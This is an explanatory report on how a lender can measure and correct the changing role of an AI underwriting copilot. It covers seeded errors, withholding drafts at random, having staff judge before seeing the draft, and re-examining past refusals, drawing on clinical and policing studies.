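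These patterns are still too uncertain to use for judging staff. The questioning pattern came from just nine people, and each participant had 15 minutes per task, so haste or lack of skill could explain some of the behaviour. The tasks also had low stakes, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. For the lender, the most useful result is probably the link between reading the task first and relying less on false information. The lender can check, without recording mouse movements, whether underwriters open the file before the draft.

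### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the lender places in a draft to test whether reviewers catch it. The miss rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers miss. It estimates the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer accepts, which is *r* in the formula for final errors. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same idea.

If underwriters catch all 60 errors seeded in a test, their true miss rate could still be above zero. With *k* seeded errors and no misses, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), which is 4.9% for 60 errors. Underwriters who missed 5% of such errors would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60. If the underwriters in the test miss one of the 60, the limit rises to almost 8%.

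Detecting a change in the miss rate takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the lender needs about 90 seeded errors in each period. Its team handles about 1,950 files a quarter, so it would have to seed about one file in 22. Each of the five underwriters would get only 18 seeded errors, too few to detect the same rise in one underwriter's miss rate more than about a quarter of the time. The lender can therefore use the test to measure the office as a whole, but not to rank individual underwriters fairly.

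The result also depends on how hard the errors are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers. The AI models caught the first, basic errors too easily for the test to be useful. Deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how the study had calculated its main measure, worked better. Omissions are also a realistic error to test for in a copilot. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write clinical notes, cites earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The lender could seed some drafts with a wrong sales figure and others with a missing fact, such as the fire at the joinery firm.

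Some test drafts should contain no errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every seeded error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, includes a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. It grades the seeded errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and spreads them over three copies so that no copy has an unrealistic number of errors. For the lender, the share of clean drafts that underwriters spoil gives *u*, the other unknown in the formula for final errors.

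Seeding doesn't measure reframing well, because the lender needs an agreed mistake to score, and an accurate summary that leads with the fall in sales doesn't contain one.

### Judgements recorded before the draft

To measure reframing, the lender can ask underwriters to read some files without the draft and record a provisional decision and their main reason. They then read the draft and make a final decision. The lender counts how often they change the decision, in which direction, and how often the main reason in the memo differs from the one they first recorded.

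Suppose the underwriters decide 100 files on their own, then see the copilot's draft and decide again. They change 14 decisions, 11 from approval to refusal and three the other way, so the switch rate is 14% and the net movement is 8 points towards refusal. People also change their minds just from reconsidering a case, so the lender has the underwriters take a second look at another 100 files without a draft. They change four decisions, two in each direction. The draft therefore accounts for roughly 10 points of the switch rate and all of the net movement.

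The reasons may reveal more about the copilot's role than the decisions do. If the main reason in 35 of the 100 memos was missing from the underwriter's first note, the drafts may have changed how she saw those cases, even where her decision stayed the same. The second-look files again show how many new reasons come from reconsidering a case. New reasons aren't necessarily bad, as the suggestion of tuberculosis showed, so somebody has to check each one against the file.

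This measurement's main weakness is that it changes the work. An underwriter who must write down her judgement before seeing the draft has to read the file, which she has stopped doing for 11 of her 30 files. The result therefore shows how the draft affects someone who has already formed a view, and probably understates its effect on someone who reads only the draft. The underwriter may also defend her first answer because it is on record.

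### Withholding drafts at random

Random withholding comes closest to measuring the copilot's overall effect on decisions. The copilot produces a draft for every file, but the lender hides it for a random selection, and underwriters handle those files as they did before the copilot arrived. Then:

influence = approval rate with drafts − approval rate without drafts

Suppose underwriters approve 124 of 200 applications when they see the draft (62%) and 140 of 200 when they don't (70%). The measured influence is −8 percentage points, so approval was less likely with the draft. Because the lender chose at random which files showed the draft, the borrowers in the two groups should be similar on average. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to +1 points, so 400 files are too few to be sure of the effect.

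The lender would need about 550 files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points. Withholding half of all drafts would provide them in less than eight weeks but, at an extra hour per file, would add 75 hours of work a week, the workload of two full-time underwriters. If the lender withheld one draft in ten, it would need about 290 withheld files, which would take around 19 weeks and add 15 hours of work a week.

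An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the drafts turned 30 approvals into refusals and 30 refusals into approvals, the measured influence would be zero. In the example, the lender can tell only that the drafts changed between 8% and 68% of decisions. The figure would be 8% if every change was from approval to refusal, and 68% if no applicant would have been refused both with and without a draft. Lijo finds the same problem in a study of software developers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. From the study's data, he calculates that AI sped up the work on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

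The hidden drafts help to narrow this down. Suppose that in each group of 200 files, 80 drafts list three or more concerns. Underwriters approve 32 of these 80 applications in the group where they see the draft and 46 of 80 in the group where they don't, a difference of 17.5 points. For the other 120, the difference is less than 2 points. Most of the influence then comes from long lists of concerns, which the lender could investigate. The lender should choose these comparisons before looking at the results, because trying enough of them will produce a large difference by chance.

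The comparison also combines several effects. Without a draft, the underwriter has to open the file, so her decisions may differ partly because she read the file and partly because she didn't see the draft's framing. Habits she picked up from the copilot will carry over to files without a draft, which makes its influence look smaller than it is. And if her manager still expects 30 files a week, she will rush the ones that take longer. Even a precise measure of the copilot's influence wouldn't show whether her decisions were better with or without the draft.

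### Which signals to combine

Suppose the edit rate falls from 12% to 4% over nine months. The drafts may need fewer corrections, or the underwriters may have stopped looking for mistakes. Asking the underwriters won't settle which explanation is right. In the simulation where most doctors missed each serious error in AI-drafted replies, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, according to epocrates. One would expect that answer whether the drafts were good or went unread. Adding another measurement separates the two explanations better.

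| What the lender notices | What it measures next | If drafts have improved | If underwriters check less or defer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer edits | Misses of equally difficult seeded errors | About the same | Higher |
| Less review time | Blind audit of finished memos | No more errors than before | Usually more errors |
| More decisions that match the draft | Judgements recorded before the draft | First judgements match the draft more often too | First judgements match no more often, but underwriters switch more |

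The seeded errors have to be equally hard to spot in both periods. Otherwise a higher miss rate could mean that the errors had become subtler.

The copilot can also improve while underwriters sensibly check it less. Underwriters then miss more seeded errors, but the audit finds no more errors in finished memos than before. The copilot's role has changed without yet doing measurable harm, and the lender still has to decide whether to approve the change.

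The task mix is more useful when combined with random withholding. If requests for recommendations rise sharply but withholding shows that the copilot has little influence on decisions, the underwriters may be asking out of curiosity. If its influence grows while the mix stays the same, underwriters have started to decide cases based on summaries that nobody thinks of as advice.

### What the provider and the lender can each see

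The provider knows when it changes the model, the filters or the features, and it may hold logs of requests and responses. The lender knows what its underwriters decided, how many files they had that week and which borrowers later defaulted. Neither can explain a change in the copilot's role from its own records. Rao and colleagues quote a similar assessment of the wider AI industry, that developers, hosts and providers each have "only partial information".

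A record of software changes can keep an organisation from misreading its usage figures. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examines audit logs from 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. Use of AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompts. The drafts had probably become more useful, but someone who had only the usage figures might have concluded that staff were becoming dependent on the tool. The lender should therefore ask the copilot's provider for the date and nature of every change, and keep its own record of changes to the system prompt.

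An organisation can see more if it runs the model itself. The Brussels hospital hosts its assistant on its own server and can trace each response to a model version. A group of physicians tries each new version before everyone gets it. The server cost $400,000, although Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model could run on hardware costing less than $50,000. A lender that buys its copilot as a service could negotiate for access to the logs of its staff's requests. Privacy law and promises to other customers may limit what else the provider can share.

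If an underwriter pastes a file into a chatbot on her personal account, neither the lender nor the provider will see it. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem, and strict monitoring of the official copilot could make it worse by giving staff a reason to use other tools.

### Measuring the work without spying on staff

The lender has good reason to limit what it collects, because an underwriter could reasonably object that these measurements amount to surveillance. It can still measure the copilot's role, since most of the questions are about the office rather than her.

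*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring with group-level signals only. It rules out profiling users, tracking them across sessions and penalizing them automatically, and it leaves people to interpret the results. One signal is very similar text that recurs in unrelated work. The lender could count how often memos on different borrowers give the same main risk in nearly the same words, without knowing who signed them. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test it on data.

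The lender's records need to show that a file was still unopened when somebody signed the memo, but not who signed it. Removing names offers limited protection in a team of five, since a manager may guess whose results changed the figures by recalling who was on leave the week they improved. The lender could report results quarterly, delete the detailed logs once the results are calculated, and keep the results out of performance reviews. It would lose little, because 18 seeded errors per person are too few to judge anyone by. An underwriter could still receive her own results privately, which might help her notice a habit.

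Keeping the results out of performance reviews also makes them more accurate. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to improve it. If the manager demands more edits, underwriters can make trivial ones, such as changing "fell" to "declined". If he demands longer reading times, they can leave the file open without reading it. If he rewards them for catching seeded errors, they may search for the kinds of mistake the lender usually plants and neglect the rest. The participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easiest to find. For the lender, that would mean relying on edit counts because the software already produces them.

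### Seeding errors safely

A seeded error in a live application could harm the applicant. If the lender adds a false default to the joiner's summary and the underwriter believes it, the joiner may lose the loan. The false default could also end up in his refusal letter, which has to give the lender's real reasons, or stay in the file for the next underwriter to find.

The safest method is to use closed applications in a separate test system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends this kind of isolated environment for testing AI tools that handle patients' messages, because early tests in live records could endanger patients and corrupt data. However, underwriters may check more carefully when they know they are in a test. The lender could make the test more realistic by mixing closed files, with names and dates changed, into the normal queue, as long as the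 system can't issue decisions on them.

If the lender still wants to seed errors in live applications, it needs a stronger safeguard than the reviewer it is testing. Someone outside the lending team should keep a list of every seeded error, and the software should withhold the memo from the credit committee and the customer until that person has removed the error and the underwriter has reconsidered the case with the correct draft. The lender should never seed errors in an urgent application or a letter to a customer. A hospital would have even less reason to take this risk with live patients, because an hour's delay could matter.

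Staff should know that the lender seeds errors, but not when, and they should have a say in the rules. The lender should count test files towards their workload, because otherwise the test would take up some of the reading time it is meant to measure.

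## How to correct a copilot whose role has changed

By the ninth month, the lender finds that 30% of requests to the copilot ask for something close to a recommendation, and that each underwriter leaves about 11 of her 30 weekly files unread. These problems have different causes, so they need different corrections. An on-screen warning won't give underwriters more time to read files. Hiring a sixth underwriter could, but it won't stop the other five from asking the copilot which concern matters most.

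The table lists the lender's options, from the least disruptive to the most.

| Correction | Cause it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the interface | Reviewers accept drafts without thinking about them | A minute or two per file | Staff click through the prompts |
| Have the person judge first | The draft shapes the underwriter's view before she has one | 40 minutes for each file she now skips | She writes a token judgement, or rejects good advice |
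| Restrict tasks or outputs | Staff ask for more than the approval allows | Some useful answers | Staff reword requests or use private chatbots |
| Restore time and staffing | The workload leaves no time to check | A salary, or slower decisions | Managers fill the time with more files |
| Approve the new role | The copilot may do the new job well, but nobody has tested it | Weeks of testing | The test only ratifies a habit |
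| Suspend use | The harm is serious, or nobody knows how far it extends | Half the office's capacity | Use continues in secret, or nobody decides when to resume |
| Reopen past decisions | Applicants have already suffered harm | An hour or more per case | Records are missing, or applicants have moved on |

### Changing what the reviewer sees

The easiest changes are to add a warning, an explanation of the copilot's answer or a confidence rating. Warnings made no difference in the experiments with biased writing assistants. Confidence ratings have a more basic problem because language models can't yet express uncertainty reliably, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

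A stronger change, called a cognitive forcing function, makes people think before they can accept the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

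When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right ingredient 8% of the time. For participants with a forcing function, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the explanations didn't protect participants from bad advice, and the forcing functions only partly did.

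Across all the meals, however, the two groups with AI did equally well, at 56% and 57%. This implies that the forcing functions made participants less accurate when the AI was correct, with a success rate of roughly 67% instead of 72%. If the same differences held for a lender whose copilot is wrong in only 5% of drafts, adding forcing functions would gain it about 10 right decisions in every 1,000 and lose it about 48. They might still be worthwhile if following a wrong draft does far more harm than overruling a right one.

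More recent work suggests that the content of the prompt matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both was no better, and may have been worse. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a lender that chose its prompts by staff survey could pick the less effective one.

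The cautious summary of the joinery firm's file is based on the assumption that last year was ordinary. An underwriter who has to name that assumption might check the file and find the fire. Ghosh and colleagues tested plans for writing tasks, not summaries of loan files, so the lender would have to test whether the prompt also works for these summaries. It would also have to repeat the test after a few months, because underwriters may by then have learned to type the same assumption every time.

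### Judging before the draft arrives

The lender can also have the software withhold the draft until the underwriter has read the file and recorded a provisional decision and her main reason for it. This addresses reframing more directly than a prompt does, because she forms her own questions before she sees the draft. Reading the 11 files she now skips would take her more than seven hours a week. For five underwriters, the total is about 37 hours a week, or one full-time job.

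The evidence that this order improves decisions is mixed. In the trial of 70 US physicians, those who formed their own view first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. In the meal experiment, deciding first was one of three forcing functions, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other two.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried a version of this order with real patients. Its copilot, AI Consult, reads what a clinician has entered about a patient and returns a green, yellow or red response. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can keep her decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. For clinicians without it, the software silently logged the alerts it would have shown. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model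 powered the tool, funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use AI Consult and then mostly let them use it on their own. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. From March, Penda promoted the tool actively. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and clinicians received coaching and saw how their own rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

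Clinical errors also fell further after this change. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the next seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%.

Coaching may not explain all of this. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the threshold for alerts and fixed a delay that had made them arrive too late. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in errors in ordering tests was slightly smaller in the second period. The study found no significant difference in whether patients said they felt better. Still, clinicians' response to the alerts changed within weeks while the model stayed the same. That is encouraging for a lender that wants to change its underwriters' habits.

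The lender would need a different measure from Penda's, though. Penda counted how often clinicians resolved red alerts, but some clinicians who kept their decisions despite an alert were right. When a red alert about the diagnosis was still unresolved at the end of a visit, independent physicians found a diagnostic error only 46% of the time. Ranking clinicians by how often they resolved alerts could have taught some of them to follow wrong ones. A lender worried about overreliance could use the same coaching and individual feedback, but give the feedback privately and base it on both the errors an underwriter catches and the good drafts she makes worse.

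A later trial at Penda shows the opposite risk, that people who judge first will ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients. This time, clinicians had no extra incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant.

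An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 634 of those, the panel had rated the advice as safe and appropriate, so clinicians must often have set aside good advice. The trial had no group that received coaching, so it can't show that coaching would have helped.

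Penda also learned that clinicians found it awkward to change course when an alert arrived after they had explained the treatment to the patient. An underwriter would have a similar problem if she read the draft after phoning the joinery firm with a refusal, so the lender should release the draft as soon as she has recorded her own view.

### Restricting tasks and restoring time

The employee who maintains the system prompt can instruct the copilot not to rank concerns or predict what the credit committee will think. This might take an afternoon, but underwriters can get around the restriction without meaning to. For example, an underwriter might ask "Which pages should I read first?" as a request for help with reading, and still learn from the answer which concerns the copilot ranks highest. The lender should test the restriction with reworded requests, including some from underwriters'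 own logs.

People who receive a copilot's output can also restrict what they accept. Prosecutors in King County, in Washington state, issued a moratorium on police narratives drafted by AI, according to The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police ‘AI wild west’*. The lender's credit committee could similarly return any memo whose main reason doesn't cite a page in the applicant's file. Unlike a change to the system prompt, this would also cover text from an underwriter's private chatbot. It wouldn't catch a true reason that the underwriter would never have considered important without the draft.

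Neither restriction gives underwriters more time. To do that, the lender must hire a sixth underwriter or accept slower decisions. The first Penda study suggests that people need time to act on a copilot's advice as well as to check it. Visits lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and the gap was widest where the tool had responded most often. A lender that counts all of a copilot's time savings in its staffing plan leaves no time for checking the advice or acting on it.

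Some of the restored time should go to work without the copilot, especially for the underwriter who joined in the fourth month and has never built a case from the file alone. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* reports a similar recommendation from London Assembly member Marina Ahmad, who argues that newer officers should analyse some evidence by hand so that they can recognise when a tool is wrong. Writing two memos a week unaided would take the new underwriter about two extra hours.

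The manager can undo all of this by treating the extra time as spare capacity, so the lender needs to check both whether it has budgeted the hours and whether underwriters are opening more files.

### Approving the role the copilot now has

If the copilot is good at deciding which files need a full reading, the lender may do better to approve that role than to forbid it, since relying more on a copilot is sometimes right. But passing a test as a drafting aid doesn't show that a copilot can screen files well.

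The lender could test the copilot silently, as Penda did when it logged alerts that clinicians couldn't see. For about seven weeks, the copilot would record which files it would let underwriters skip, without showing them, while underwriters read every file. If it flagged 45 of the 60 problem files among 1,000, as in the earlier example, the estimated share of problem files it catches would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%.

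Whether 75% is good enough depends on the size of the loans. At the current rate, underwriters would skip about 367 of the 1,000 files. Reading those would take about 244 hours, or around 16 hours for each missed problem if it uncovered all 15. That is probably worthwhile for a $200,000 loan but may not be for a $10,000 one. The lender could approve screening for small loans only, and set the size limit before it sees the results.

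This test takes a lot of underwriters' time, because they have to read everything while it runs. It also can't detect problems that both the copilot and the underwriters miss. The approval should name the model version and lapse when the provider changes it, since Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results are tied to one version. In Europe, approving a new purpose may bring new legal duties.

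The test is of little use if the lender has already decided to go ahead. According to the British Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, up to 10 police forces are due to try AI tools that help officers sort and summarise digital evidence in 2026–27. This is a sensible way to test a new role, but the Home Office has also announced that all forces will get the tools in 2027, so the government would have to reverse a published plan if the results were poor. A lender's staff would face similar pressure to approve the copilot if their manager had already left a job unfilled, assuming it would pass.

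### Suspending use

In June 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work. Alex Murray, the interim director of Police.AI, a new national centre for AI in policing, explained the decision to the *Financial Times*. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that some forces were using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them, and that Murray had intervened to stop some rollouts.

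EFE's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026) reports that the pause covered only documents that go to the courts, where an invented detail could affect a case. Officers could still use AI to search hours of street-camera footage for a suspect or to look for child abuse material online. This kept some of the benefits of AI and spared officers from watching distressing material. The lender could likewise suspend draft memos but keep the list of missing documents.

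Murray also said that every force had a good policy telling staff to check everything Copilot produced. He still thought the pause was necessary, which suggests that he didn't think telling staff to check was enough. An officer could believe she has checked a document because she read it and found it plausible, but Police Professional points out that this is a much weaker safeguard than comparing it with the original evidence.

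It isn't clear how binding the pause was. EFE describes it as a request and IBTimes UK as an order. The Justice Gap notes that chief constables decide independently which tools to buy, so a national centre may have to rely on persuasion. The condition for resuming is also vague. EFE reports that the pause applies until there are adequate controls, and IBTimes UK quotes Murray as wanting accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction and doesn't tell a force which test a tool must pass.

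Meanwhile, the government is preparing to expand related uses of AI. In July it said it would change the law to let AI help review evidence, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, and Police.AI will pilot automatic summaries of digital material. Police Professional reports that the centre is also developing tools to prepare and check case files. Pausing unassessed commercial tools while testing others is consistent, provided officers understand which tools are paused and which are being tested.

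If the lender fully suspended the copilot, each file would take 150 minutes, and its five underwriters would finish only 75 of the 150 files that arrive each week. They would also be out of practice. Ahmad recommends that London's police have a tested fallback for every AI system they depend on. The lender could test its own by turning off the copilot for one day each quarter and measuring how much work gets done. Without a tested fallback, managers may hesitate to suspend the copilot when they need to, or underwriters may turn to private chatbots to keep up.

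### Reopening past decisions

Stopping a harmful use doesn't help the people it has already affected. In the Derbyshire case that led to a review of several rape convictions, a detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Police Professional reported in August that the detective was suspended and no charges had been brought. Neither its account nor EFE's mentions a national search for other cases in which officers used AI to prepare court documents before the pause.

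Such a search would need good records. Police Professional lists questions a defence lawyer might ask, including what information an officer gave the AI, what it produced, and whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence. A force that didn't keep the prompts and outputs can't answer these questions, and may not be able to list the cases.

Disciplining staff doesn't identify all the decisions that relied on the copilot's output. The IOPC says some forces have handled AI-related misconduct investigations themselves, and advises forces to refer a case if they are in doubt. Those investigations examine what an officer did. A force still has to find out separately which decisions relied on the output, even where the officers involved broke no rule.

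People affected by a decision also need a way to challenge it. In their conceptual article *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) recommend complaint channels, procedures to correct or retract wrong AI-generated information, and access to a person who can review it. They also recommend that organisations assign these tasks to specific people or teams. But a refused applicant rarely knows that a copilot affected the decision, so the lender can't rely on complaints to find these cases.

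### A correction path for the underwriting copilot

The lender is more likely to act in time if it writes down who will do what before a problem appears. Its rule might look like this:

| Element | The lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10% of a month's sample of 200 requests ask for something close to a recommendation |
| Owner | The head of lending |
| Immediate power | The employee who maintains the copilot can switch off features for ten working days without permission |
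| Deadline | Restriction within one working day; the owner's decision within ten |
| Notice | Underwriters, the credit committee and the provider on the day of the restriction |
| Check | Reading habits after four weeks; missed seeded errors after twelve |
| Resuming | Two months in a row in which underwriters open 98% of files before the draft, and a miss rate no higher than in the first quarter of use |
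| If the deadline passes | The restriction stays in force, and the chief executive takes over the decision |

The trigger would rarely go off by accident. If the true share of requests for something close to a recommendation stayed at its first-month level of 5%, a sample of 200 would exceed 10% only about once in a thousand months. If the share rose steadily from 5% to 30% over the nine months, the trigger would probably have caught the change by the fourth month. The lender adopted the trigger only in the ninth month, when 60 of the 200 requests were of this kind.

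The rule separates the power to restrict from the power to decide, because the people who notice drift may lack the authority to correct it. The employee who maintains the copilot sees the logs first but can't hire anyone. He can switch off free-text questions, which underwriters use to get recommendations, and leave the summaries, lists of concerns and draft memos in place. He also stops the automatic deletion of logs, because logs from the third month, when the first such question appeared, could soon be deleted.

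In his notice, he tells underwriters what has changed and why. He also tells them they won't be disciplined for questions they asked before the notice, since the approval never mentioned ranking concerns. Underwriters who fear punishment are more likely to hide what they did. He tells the committee that some memos may contain reasons that came from the copilot, and that underwriters haven't been reading every file. He asks the provider to keep its logs and list any updates since the third month.

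The head of lending then has ten working days to find the causes and choose corrections. She blocks the copilot's recommendations, but this deals only with the questions and not with the unread files, so she also caps the workload at 25 files per underwriter and hires a temporary sixth underwriter. The software will hold back each draft until the underwriter has opened the file and recorded a first judgement. If she later wants the copilot to recommend or screen, she can have it tested for that role.

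The lender can't tell from the logs whether these corrections worked, because requests for recommendations will fall to zero now that the underwriters can no longer make them. It looks instead at what the underwriters do with files and drafts. Suppose that after four weeks they open nearly every file, but many of their first judgements are just "seems fine". The manager discusses a few of those files with each underwriter and asks what she would have put in the memo without the draft. After twelve weeks there have been enough seeded errors to compare the miss rate with the first quarter's. If both conditions for resuming are met, the lender allows free-text questions again for factual matters, such as a contract's end date.

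#### Which refusals to re-examine

The office handled about 4,500 files from the third month to the ninth. If underwriters refused 38% of them, as in the earlier example, that is about 1,700 refusals. Re-examining each for an hour would take one underwriter most of a year, so the lender has to choose which ones to re-examine.

Correction starts with the logs. Suppose they show that the copilot gave something close to a recommendation on 240 of the refused applications. In 60 of these, the application was borderline and the main reason in the memo closely matches the copilot's answer. Reviewers should start with those 60, because the copilot is most likely to have changed their outcomes. Applications that broke a fixed lending rule can wait, since any underwriter would have refused them.

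An underwriter who didn't handle the original application reads each file without the draft or the old memo, and decides using only what the lender knew at the time. Underwriters often disagree about borderline cases, so some decisions would change even if the copilot had done no harm. For comparison, the lender mixes in 60 equally borderline refusals from the first month. Suppose the new reviewers would approve 15 of the 60 recent cases (25%) and 6 of the 60 older ones (10%). The difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28, is enough reason to re-examine the other 180 refusals on the list. The lender should also check a random sample of refusals that aren't on the list, in case its search missed reworded requests.

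The joinery firm is among the first 60. Its memo gives the housebuilder's right to cancel as the main reason for refusal, and according to the log, the copilot had predicted that the committee would "probably worry about the cancellation clause". The new underwriter reads about the fire on page 31 and would have approved the loan. Either decision was defensible, so this doesn't prove the refusal was wrong. But the firm may have lost the loan because of an influence the lender had never approved, which is reason enough to offer it a new decision.

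The lender writes to the firm, says it has reviewed the refusal, and offers to consider up-to-date accounts without a fee. If it gave the firm a reason it now knows is inaccurate, it corrects that too. By then the firm may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, or lost the contract because it didn't have the machine, and a new loan wouldn't make up for either.

Most applicants whose files went unread got their loans, so re-examining refusals won't reveal most of the harm. The lender can't withdraw the loans, but it can read a sample of the files and contact any borrowers who seem likely to struggle with repayments. It should also attach a note to every memo it has found unreliable, so that next year's underwriter doesn't start from the same summary.
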